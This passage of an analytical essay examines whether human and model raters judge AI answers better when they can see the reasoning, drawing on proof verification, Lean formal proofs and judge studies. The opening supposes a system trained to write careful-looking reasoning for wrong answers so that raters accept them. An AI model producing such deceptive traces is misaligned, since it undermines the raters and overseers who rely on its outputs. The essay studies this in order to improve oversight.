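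The theorem requires the rater to know how often each kind of trace accompanies each kind of answer. Suppose further training teaches the system to write careful-looking traces for 35 of its 40 wrong answers as well. A rater who keeps the old rule now accepts 75 outputs, of which 40 are correct, and rejects 25, of which 5 are wrong. They are right 45 times, fewer than if they had never seen a trace. A rater who knew the new frequencies would go back to accepting everything and be right 60 times. Even an author who picks evidence only to serve themselves can't make a rater who knows the frequencies worse off on average. But people who rate a newly trained model don't know how often it writes careful-looking traces for wrong answers.

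Blackwell's rater also has unlimited ability to process what they see. A person with ten minutes per item may spend eight of them reading, which leaves less time to attempt the problem themselves. Model judges have a similar problem called context rot, where their performance drops as the text gets longer.

In mathematics, this second assumption would make proofs unnecessary. Whether 8051 is composite follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a rater who could work out every consequence of what they know would not need to see its factors. Certificates such as these factors are valuable only because real raters can't do that. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to whether raters should see the reasoning, since its assumptions rule out both the main benefit of showing it and the main danger.

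### What disappears in each domain

How much a rater loses depends on what is left once the reasoning is gone.

| Output | What the bare version keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical answer | A number or formula, which the rater can sometimes substitute or approximate | Intermediate results, the place where an error entered, grounds for partial credit |
| Proof | A verdict of "true" or "false" | The entire argument |
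| Program | The source code | Comments and tests, and also the program's behaviour if raters can't run it |

### Numbers and formulas

Written steps let a rater check a calculation piece by piece. Suppose a problem takes twelve steps and the rater gets each one right 95% of the time. If they see only the final answer and have to solve the problem themselves, they will reach the right result only about 54% of the time (0.95¹²). And if their result differs from the system's, they can't tell who made a mistake or at which step.

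Raters who can see the steps can compare each one with their own work as they go. Their own mistakes no longer accumulate, because each check starts from the line above, and they can redo any line they disagree with. If the solution contains one wrong step, they have a 95% chance of doing that step correctly and noticing the error. This calculation assumes that the rater's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, which is false if the rater accepts a wrong line like "five colours, so five ways".

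Knowing where an error is lets whoever corrects the solution keep the rest. It also lets graders give partial credit. Graders of olympiad proofs use a scale from 0 to 7, and a solution that fails only at the end can earn most of the marks, while a wrong answer with no reasoning earns none.

A formula without a derivation gives a rater more to check than a count without one. Someone who doubts that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6 can add the first thousand terms. They get about 1.644, and π²/6 is about 1.645. This rules out a value such as 1.71, though it doesn't prove the formula.

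*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in the summer of 2026 with ten research problems about constants such as π and e. Anyone could check the formulas numerically, but proving them was hard. Eight had proofs that the organisers had not published, and two were open conjectures. Sorani and colleagues place evidence on a "trust spectrum", with numerical checks at the soft end, symbolic algebra by computer in the middle, and proofs checked line by line by a machine at the hard end.

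The formula passed the numerical test in every case, but this was almost no evidence that the submitted proof was sound. Reviewers judged 6% of the written proofs correct where the supporting code included only numerical checks, compared with 52% where the code verified the algebra symbolically and 38% where it included machine-checked proofs. The entrants chose their own tools, so better entrants may simply have chosen better tools.

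### Proofs

Proofs lose the most when their reasoning is removed. The eight solved problems in the Ramanujan Challenge drew 137 submissions, all of which claimed to prove the stated formula. Reviewers who read the arguments judged 54 correct and 30 partly correct, and found major problems in 53. Without the arguments, all 137 would be reduced to the word "true", and a rater couldn't have sorted them even knowing for certain that every formula was true.

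Readers can check a long proof because it comes in pieces. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) say in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that each piece should state its assumptions and its conclusion, so that a reader only has to check whether the conclusion follows, taking earlier pieces as given. They had a language model rewrite ordinary proofs in this form and then check each piece separately.

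One example is a faulty solution to an olympiad problem. An early step shows that a certain set can't contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later step uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The difference is plain when the two statements are side by side, but a reader of the whole solution can easily miss it because they sound alike and are pages apart.

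### How reliably raters check the proofs they read

Even experts can misjudge a proof after reading it. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the human labels in one large collection of proofs are 90.4% accurate.

They also found that a checker could do fairly well on that collection without understanding any mathematics. They wrote a rule that marks a proof as right only if it contains a row of three dashes and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". It was correct 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because language models often got geometry wrong, and the models that wrote the best proofs happened to separate sections with dashes. A small text classifier reached 75%, more than five points above Claude Sonnet 4. Newer judges do better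 than these 2025 models, but a high score on such a collection may still partly reflect habits of style.

Training a judge on the collection didn't clearly fix this. The judge got better at grading proofs, but when it approved a solution to a problem with a numerical answer, that answer was hardly more likely to be right than before training. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it had mostly learned to recognise signs of a bad proof, such as missing justifications.

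More recent judges are much more accurate. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) gave six language models AI-written proofs of olympiad-level problems that human experts had already graded. The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for the weakest to 87.7% for the strongest, which is a discrimination of 0.53 to 0.75. When the task is to prove a given statement, every bare answer is the same, so a rater who can't see the proof has a discrimination of zero. All of the models' discrimination therefore comes from reading the proofs.

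The judges' verdicts depended heavily on their instructions. Instructions to go through the proof strictly step by step cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because it began to reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge that takes the steps one at a time may miss how the overall structure of a proof resolves an apparent gap. The smaller models were also inconsistent. Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict three times in a row on only 77% of the proofs in one collection.

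Naik and colleagues examined the flawed proofs that judges accepted and found two recurring mistakes. Some judges repeated the faulty reasoning almost word for word and agreed with it. Others noticed that a step lacked support, but made up the missing argument themselves and passed the proof. The researchers made use of this second habit by telling the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

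Twelve such instructions together caught 137 of 140 known errors, while the strictest single one caught 108. But some of these instructions also rejected up to 37% of correct proofs. Passing a proof when at least eight of twelve verdicts were favourable gave a better balance between catching errors and accepting correct proofs. It raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the collections.

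Research mathematics is harder to check than competition problems. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 papers containing 109 specific errors that their authors had later admitted. They ran a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, eight times on each paper and counted an error as caught if any run pointed to the right place. The model missed about 40% of the errors, whether it read the paper as written or in rewritten pieces. On competition proofs, it had found around 90% of the wrong steps. It also raised several objections per research paper that matched no admitted error, though some may have been real mistakes that nobody had disclosed.

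A stronger model, GPT-5.5, checked 16 AI-written attempts at research problems. Mathematicians had refereed the attempts and found 24 errors. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of those errors when it read the proofs as written and 66% when it read them in pieces, a difference of only about three errors. About three quarters of its objections were valid in both cases.

In the Ramanujan Challenge, three inexpensive models accepted 72% of the correct proofs and 12% of the others, a discrimination (the difference between the two rates) of 0.60. When the researchers then gave them summaries of each proof and its code, with lists of possible problems, the models became stricter and accepted 64% and 8%. Their discrimination fell slightly, to 0.56, so in this case the extra material did not make them better at telling correct proofs from the others.

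### Programs

A program without comments or tests still gives a rater a lot to inspect. This one is meant to decide whether a year is a leap year:

    def is_leap(year):
        return year % 4 == 0

The second line checks whether the year is divisible by 4. A rater who knows the calendar will notice that the program ignores the rule for centuries. The year 1900 was not a leap year, although it is divisible by 4, whereas 2000 was.

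A comment could change the verdict. With the note "for years from 1901 to 2099", the program would be correct, because 2000 is the only century year in that range. Without the comment, the rater can't tell a deliberate restriction from an oversight. But a comment such as "handles all Gregorian years" would be false, and a hurried rater might believe it. Authors can use comments to explain their intention, which the code alone often doesn't reveal, but also to argue for the code.

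A test pairs an input with the result that the program should give. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests for 2023 and 2024 but fails one for 1900. A failed test proves that the program is wrong, provided the expected result is right. Passing tests doesn't prove that the program is correct, and a system that picks its own tests can pick ones its program will pass. Raters lose least from not seeing the system's tests when they can think of better ones themselves.

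Running a program gives a result that doesn't depend on the author's choice of words or examples. A rater who can't run the code must work out its behaviour in their head, which is easy for two lines but not for a program with hundreds of branches. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment relied mostly on running the code on a few inputs of their own, which suggests they would have missed a lot by reading alone.

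Sorani and colleagues provide some evidence on how useful such material is to model judges. Participants had sent them more than a million lines of code, and human reviewers graded each submission's code as correct, partial or seriously flawed. Three models then graded the same code twice, once with a set of extra files and once without. To make these files, the researchers ran every Python script and recorded whether it finished, how long it took and what it printed. They also compiled the machine-checkable proofs and listed any gaps. The models added summaries of the code and the written proof, and a comparison of the two.

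| Judging the code | Without the extra files | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human grade | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| Share of partial or flawed code graded as correct | 30% | 15% |

Without the files, the judges agreed with the reviewers exactly as often as a judge who always answered "partial". With the files, they made half as many serious mistakes in the code's favour. The researchers gave both versions comparable budgets, so extra spending alone doesn't explain the improvement. But they didn't test the run reports and the summaries separately, so the gain may not have come from running the code.

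A large program can also be hard to run. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of AI-generated proof code, he put it in a sandbox, because such code could in theory delete his files, and soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he saw it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

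### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Buzzard's 13 million lines were a *formal proof*, which can mostly be checked without relying on a reader's judgment. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, and mathematicians most often use a system called Lean. An author writes the statement and the proof as code, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step obeys the rules, however fluent or confident the writing is.

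The most famous case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the zeros except some well-understood ones lie on a single line. A claim to have proved it, without the proof, deserves almost no credit. Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) that such claims appear every year and almost all are wrong.

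On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper explaining them. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages and later admitted he was joking. The real length was about 60,000 pages, still far more than any referee could read.

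One day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four findings. Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, as experts in number theory had already confirmed. The code compiles, as dozens of people reported. The theorem at the end of Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

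In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein records a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein found that six checkers accepted it too.

Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that another proof of the hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. It was a 940-page draft written by a human, Alessandro Masullo, in ordinary mathematical prose. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Both proofs gave the same final answer, and Masullo's was far easier to read, but Alpöge's was the one others could check completely.

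A formal proof guarantees only the statement written in the code, so people still have to read that statement. Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how a small slip can change it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Buzzard writes on Xena that in about 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. A proof checker can't detect this kind of mismatch, so a rater who accepted "checked in Lean" as a verdict on the paper would be mistaken.

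Reading the statement may take a minute or several weeks. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already contained its statement. The classification of finite simple groups, which another company's system has formalised, takes about 5,600 lines of definitions to state. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Authors can also leave gaps on purpose. Lean lets them write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or add an assumption as a new axiom, and the code still compiles. In the Ramanujan Challenge, reviewers accepted none of the submissions whose code contained such a gap, but accepted 58% of the other Lean submissions. They could therefore learn a good deal by searching the code for a few words.

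The checker itself can have bugs. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), describes an AI-assisted "disproof" of another famous conjecture that the kernel wrongly accepted in July 2026. His team pushed a fix within an hour of the bug report. Lean has since added more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them comes with a proof of its own consistency. That checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

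Until recently, formal proofs took too much work to be used in routine rating. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

None of this explains why the Riemann hypothesis is true. Rubinstein, with the help of three AI systems, has been writing an account that mathematicians can follow. The draft of 22 November, dated a day after the verdict on the theorem, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it states but does not prove.

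## Measured accuracy with and without the reasoning

To test whether raters do better with the reasoning, several experiments have compared verdicts on answers shown with and without it. Researchers usually report accuracy, which varies with the base rate, so readers have to convert the figures before comparing studies.

### From accuracy to hits and false alarms

Tu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer 500 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K collection. Ten models, including Qwen3-8B itself, then judged the answers. Qwen3-8B's verdicts were right 75.2% of the time when it was given only the answers, and 94.6% of the time when it was also given the reasoning traces. This appears to be strong evidence for showing the reasoning.

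But 94.0% of the answers were correct, so a judge that accepted every answer unread would have scored 94.0%. Qwen3-8B accepted 99.0% of the answers once it could read the traces.

Tu and colleagues report a judge's errors as shares of all the answers. Let m be the share that are correct but rejected, and w the share that are wrong but accepted. With p as the base rate again,

hit rate = (p − m)/p

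false-alarm rate = w/(1 − p)

When Qwen3-8B was given only the bare answers, 22.4% of all answers were correct ones it rejected (m) and 2.4% were wrong ones it accepted (w). Its hit rate was 71.6/94, or 76%, and its false-alarm rate was 2.4/6, or 40%. With the traces, the hit rate rose to 99.8% and the false-alarm rate to 87%. Its accuracy rose by almost 20 points, but its discrimination (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) fell from 0.36 to 0.13. The pool contained only 30 wrong answers, of which Qwen3-8B accepted 12 without the traces and 26 with them.

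The same judge appeared to get much worse on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of factual questions, where its accuracy fell from 58.2% to 33.2% when it saw the reasoning traces. Only 23.2% of the answers were correct. Its hit rate rose from 84% to 96% and its false-alarm rate from 50% to 86%, so its discrimination fell from 0.35 to 0.10. The traces affected the judge in nearly the same way in both experiments, and accuracy moved in opposite directions only because the share of correct answers differed.

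Some papers give only the accuracy A and the share of answers accepted, R. That is still enough:

hit rate = (A + R − 1 + p)/(2p)

false-alarm rate = (R − A + 1 − p)/(2(1 − p))

If exactly half of the answers are correct, discrimination is 2A − 1, so an accuracy (A) of 60% corresponds to a discrimination of only 0.2.

### People judging problems they mostly could not solve

Palod and colleagues recruited 125 high-school graduates online and randomly assigned them to five groups of 25. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged answers to eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from JEE-Bench, a collection based on the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Four of the eight answers were wrong. All participants had four problems in common, and the other four varied from person to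 person. Participants earned three dollars plus 25 cents for each correct verdict.

The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its full reasoning trace. One group saw only the problem and the answer. A second also saw the trace, and a third saw another model's summary of it. The remaining groups saw either an argument that the answer was right or arguments on both sides, written afterwards by a different model.

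| Shown with the answer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.06 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.21 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.15 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.16 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.21 |

Reading the traces raised acceptance of correct answers by 14.6 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong answers about the same. Palod and colleagues nonetheless call both the traces and the one-sided arguments "persuasive but not informative", and say that both increased acceptance whether or not the answer was correct. If the traces had only been persuasive, acceptance of wrong answers should have risen too. The description fits the one-sided arguments a little better, because they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but they also raised acceptance of correct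 answers by 13.6 points.

The paper's main measure is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The group that saw only answers had the highest false trust, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for the group that saw traces. Yet Palod and colleagues write that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with the bare answer. In a footnote, they attribute the answer-only group's high rate to the participants' limited knowledge, but the study was designed to test people with limited knowledge. They also write that only the two-sided arguments improved both rates, but the summary improved both too, by smaller amounts.

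None of these differences is very certain, because each group gave only about 100 verdicts on correct answers and 100 on wrong ones. At that sample size, a rate near 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The standard error is about 0.07 for one group's discrimination and about 0.10 for the difference between two groups. The trace group's advantage of 0.15 over the bare-answer group is therefore about 1.5 standard errors, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.04 to 0.34. Seeing the traces may have helped a lot or not at all. The rise in the hit rate is more certain, at 2.2 standard errors. The four groups that saw some text are too close together to rank.

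These estimates treat the verdicts as independent, but each person gave eight of them and half of all the verdicts concerned the same four problems, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat different.

The result for bare answers matches the solve-or-guess model, which predicts a discrimination close to zero for people who can solve almost none of the problems. The measured discrimination of 0.06 is within one standard error of zero.

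### Readers who found the trace helpful

After each verdict, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published percentages for the trace group are detailed enough to work out the underlying counts.

| Reader's opinion of the trace | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 | 0.04 |
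| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 | 0.30 |

When people found the reasoning trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer and could hardly tell right ones from wrong ones. Most of the group's ability to tell them apart came from cases where people did not find the trace helpful.

This is harder to interpret because people gave their verdict first, and someone who had just rejected an answer may have been reluctant to call its reasoning helpful. But it is also possible that a trace helps most when readers find it unconvincing. A reader who cannot follow the reasoning, or sees the model change its answer several times, has a reason for doubt that the answer alone would not have given them.

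### Whether the rater could already solve the problem

Before showing each answer, Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether they could solve the problem. This table gives the accuracy of their verdicts on the answers.

| Shown with the answer | "I know the answer immediately" | "I might be able to solve it" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
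| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments on both sides | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who couldn't solve the problem did slightly worse than a coin toss when they saw only the final answer, and 12 points better with the reasoning trace. Those who said they knew the answer did best with only the final answer, and were 16 points less accurate with the trace.

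The apparent harm to people who knew the answer rests on very few verdicts. The paper doesn't report the number, but a score of 63.6% is possible only if it is a multiple of 11 (or above 100, which is implausible here). The bare-answer group's overall average implies that about 40 of its verdicts came from people who said they knew the answer. If the trace group gave 22 such verdicts, the 16-point gap has a standard error of about 12 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

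There is better evidence that reasoning traces helped raters who did not claim to know the answer. Across the two groups of such raters combined, accuracy was about 47% with bare answers and 60% with traces, on roughly 160 and 180 verdicts. The difference is more than two standard errors, but it is only suggestive because nobody planned this comparison before seeing the results.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with more capable raters, 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test in mathematics and reading. Each student judged answers to school competition problems of medium difficulty, eight with the AI's written justification and eight without. They were right 83.6% of the time without it and 80.9% with it. With about 150 verdicts in each condition, that small drop could be chance, but a large gain is unlikely. Half of the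 answers in the pool were wrong, so discrimination was roughly 0.67 without the justification and 0.62 with it. The students could already judge most of the answers correctly without the justification, so it had little room to improve their accuracy.

### Explanations of facts

An explanation of a fact, unlike a calculation, often consists of more facts, which the reader cannot check any more easily than the answer itself.

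Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw a reply from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The reply came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources. Participants chose their own answer rather than rating Theta's, but with only two options, agreeing with Theta amounts to accepting its answer, so the results can be converted in the same way.

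| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 |

The negative values arise because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible than the right one. The absolute figures are therefore a poor guide to results on ordinary questions, but the rows can be compared with each other.

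The explanation made people agree with Theta more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Discrimination rose by 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.05, so any improvement was small and uncertain. The links raised discrimination by 0.16, more than three standard errors. They led to material Theta hadn't written, whereas the explanation consisted only of Theta's own statements.

Participants opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the replies that included links. When Theta was wrong, participants chose the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a link and 24.2% if they didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

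The researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain why a given answer was correct, even when it wasn't. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer they were meant to support. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted it, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions evidently helped some readers, although the comparison involves only three questions.

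An argument for a correct answer can make people trust that answer less. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated how plausible answers were, with and without arguments written by a language model. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers and lowered those of correct ones. The paper suggests that when a model argues that something obvious is "plausible", readers may infer that it is at most plausible. Plausibility ratings can't be converted into hits and false alarms, but both changes made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

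### Strong and weak model judges

Once converted, Tu and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-8B's answers on NQ support their conclusion that reasoning traces mislead weak judges, but cast doubt on their view that strong judges can sometimes use the traces as evidence.

| Judge | Hit rate, without → with trace | False-alarm rate, without → with trace | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 0.35 → 0.10 | 58.2% → 33.2% |
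| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 0.58 → 0.54 | 74.0% → 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 0.46 → 0.52 | 63.4% → 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 0.62 → 0.48 | 75.8% → 84.0% |

With the traces, Claude's accuracy rose 8 points, to the highest of any judge. But over three quarters of the answers were wrong, so almost any judge would have become more accurate by being stricter. Claude rejected many more wrong answers, but it also rejected 44% of the correct ones, and its discrimination between the two fell. Of the three strong judges, only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved in discrimination, and only slightly.

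The instructions may explain some of this. Tu and colleagues told the judges to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, and counted "uncertain" as a rejection. Reasoning traces often contain hesitation, such as text that proposes a date, questions it and then returns to it. A careful judge could well become less certain of a correct answer after reading that, without thinking it was wrong.

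The strong judges' caution also disappeared when a better model wrote the reasoning. The next table compares their discrimination on three sets of answers. The middle column comes from 70 correct and 70 wrong answers to competition problems in MATH-500.

| Judge | NQ, answers by Qwen3-8B | MATH-500, answers by Qwen3-8B | NQ, answers by DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.10 | 0.36 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 0.08 |
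| GPT-4o | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.91 → 0.80 | 0.77 → 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.17 → 0.13 | 0.61 → 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 → 0.48 | 0.27 → 0.24 | 0.80 → 0.15 |

The last column shows by far the largest losses. Claude accepted 12% of DeepSeek's wrong answers on NQ without the traces and 63% with them. GPT-4o went from 17% to 87%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when it leads to a wrong answer. A trace can't prove a fact such as when a company opened its first American office, so a judge that doesn't already know the date can rely only on the writer's apparent confidence.

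In arithmetic, a strong judge could make better use of the same model's reasoning. Seeing DeepSeek's reasoning traces with its GSM8K answers raised Claude's hit rate from 57% to 88% and its false-alarm rate from 14% to 27%, so Claude's discrimination improved from 0.44 to 0.61. The false-alarm rates are based on only 22 wrong answers, of which Claude accepted three without the traces and six with them. Qwen3-8B's discrimination on the same answers fell from 0.37 to 0.10 with the traces.

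Accuracy was again a poor guide to discrimination on the full set of MATH-500 problems. Qwen3-8B had answered 84.8% of them correctly. Its accuracy as a judge rose from 85.0% to 86.6% when it could read the traces, but its discrimination fell from 0.37 to 0.13. GPT-4o's discrimination barely changed, at 0.78 without the traces and 0.79 with them, so its loss on the balanced set may not be real.

Another small judge, Llama 3 8B, appears to be more accurate with the traces on both versions of MATH-500, but its two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. With the traces, it accepted 49 of the 70 wrong answers in the balanced set but only about 25 of the 76 in the full set. If the 70 came from those 76, either its verdicts changed greatly between runs or one of the figures is wrong.

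Tu and colleagues also changed the reasoning without changing the answer. They inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of each trace, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. On NQ, this cut the share of answers that Qwen3-8B accepted from 91% to 61%. GPT-4o's share fell from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24% to 1%. With the statements at the end of the trace instead, GPT-4o still accepted 39%. The statements carried no information about the answer because the researchers had added them, although a judge could reasonably distrust a model that seemed to ramble. When all four opening statements were false, GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers than when they were true.

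More recent judges also tend to accept more answers when they see reasoning. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge proposed answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The judges saw the picture and the answer, with or without an explanation. Adding step-by-step reasoning raised the average share of correct answers they accepted from 76.7% to 88.3%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted from 57.6% to 71.4%. Accuracy fell by less than two points, which hid the large rise in accepted errors.

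Average discrimination in this experiment hardly changed, from 0.19 to 0.17. Cai and colleagues also used a measure from signal detection theory that separates a judge's ability to tell answers apart from its willingness to accept them. The explanations clearly made the judges more willing to accept answers but did not clearly change their ability to tell them apart.

Two of the newest judges were exceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was the best at telling the answers apart, had a discrimination of 0.52 without the reasoning and 0.50 with it. GPT-5.6 Luna improved from 0.06 to 0.13 with step-by-step reasoning, and to 0.22 with a plain justification instead. So a capable judge doesn't necessarily become more lenient when it reads an explanation, but it may not benefit either.

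### Letting the judge reason first

Tu and colleagues, citing computing costs, had the judges in their experiments reply with a single word, without reasoning first. A judge shown only the final answer to a competition problem had to decide whether it was correct without writing out any calculation. A judge that also saw the trace had no other worked solution to compare it with.

Zhu and colleagues compared both ways of judging, using the 40 answers the students had judged and small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

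| Judge's procedure | Accuracy on bare answers | Accuracy with the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Short reasoning before the verdict | 85.0% | 90.8% |

The 30-point gain in the first row comes partly from how the researchers chose the answers. They picked half of the 40 because an immediate verdict on the bare answer had been wrong, which almost guaranteed accuracy close to 50% on bare answers. On a random sample of answers, the judges would probably have started higher and gained less.

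The second row, where judges could write a few lines of their own, is more informative. With that chance to think, they did as well on bare answers as they did with someone else's justification and no chance to think. Adding the justification raised their accuracy by about six percentage points, or seven more correct verdicts out of 120. That difference could be chance, but the results show no sign that reading the justification harmed judges who had a chance to think.

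A developer who hides the reasoning in mathematics can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy by having the judge try to solve the problem. This takes more computing time and helps only when the judge has some chance of solving it. It would do little for a factual question when the judge lacks the needed information.

### Who gains from reading the reasoning

Palod and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Tu and colleagues. People who didn't already know the answer appeared to gain from the traces, while weak model judges such as Qwen3-8B usually got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the ability to solve problems were all that mattered, both should have gained, because both had something to learn.

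The likely explanation is that solving a problem and checking a solution are different abilities. A high-school graduate who can't find the trick for an integral may still notice that a line of algebra doesn't follow. A small model may be unable to do either. It may also make the same errors as the writer, particularly when it wrote the traces itself, as Qwen3-8B did. A rater's accuracy on a bare answer depends on whether they can solve the problem, while the effect of adding the reasoning depends on whether they can check it.

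This would also explain why the gains are clearer for mathematics than for factual questions. Kim and colleagues' participants had few ways to test an explanation other than looking for contradictions, and even strong judges could make little use of DeepSeek's reasoning about facts. In both cases, the people or models judging the answers accepted more of them without becoming much better at choosing between them, and some became far worse.

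The ability to check answers does not fully explain the disagreement about small models in mathematics. On MATH-500 problems, Zhu and colleagues' judges gained a great deal from a justification when they had to answer at once, while Qwen3-8B's discrimination fell by more than half under a similar restriction. Part of the gap comes from how Zhu and colleagues chose their answers. Their judges may also have been better at mathematics than Qwen3-8B, or less likely to make the same mistakes as the writer. An experiment that gave both sets of judges the same answers and traces could settle this.

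The length and layout of the reasoning probably matter too. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, 50 people looked for errors that researchers had planted in solutions of about four steps, mostly to easy problems. Readers picked out the faulty step 95.5% of the time when the reasoning was plain step-by-step, but only 57.1% of the time when the solution began with a plan and then carried it out. The task differed from judging an answer, because every trace contained at most one planted error and participants knew to look for it. But the result shows that ordinary readers can check reasoning well when it is short and simple. The raw traces in Palod and colleagues' study were much longer, with repeated second thoughts, and the problems were far harder.

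## What the loss does to the training signal

In training, a verdict matters only through the reward it produces. Suppose an output gets a reward of 1 if the rater accepts it and 0 otherwise. On average, a correct output then earns the hit rate and a wrong one earns the false-alarm rate, so

expected reward gap = hit rate − false-alarm rate = discrimination

This gap is the only part of the reward that favours right answers over wrong ones. A rater who accepts nearly everything gives more reward than a strict one, but common training methods cancel most of that difference. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely, so a bonus that every answer receives has no effect.

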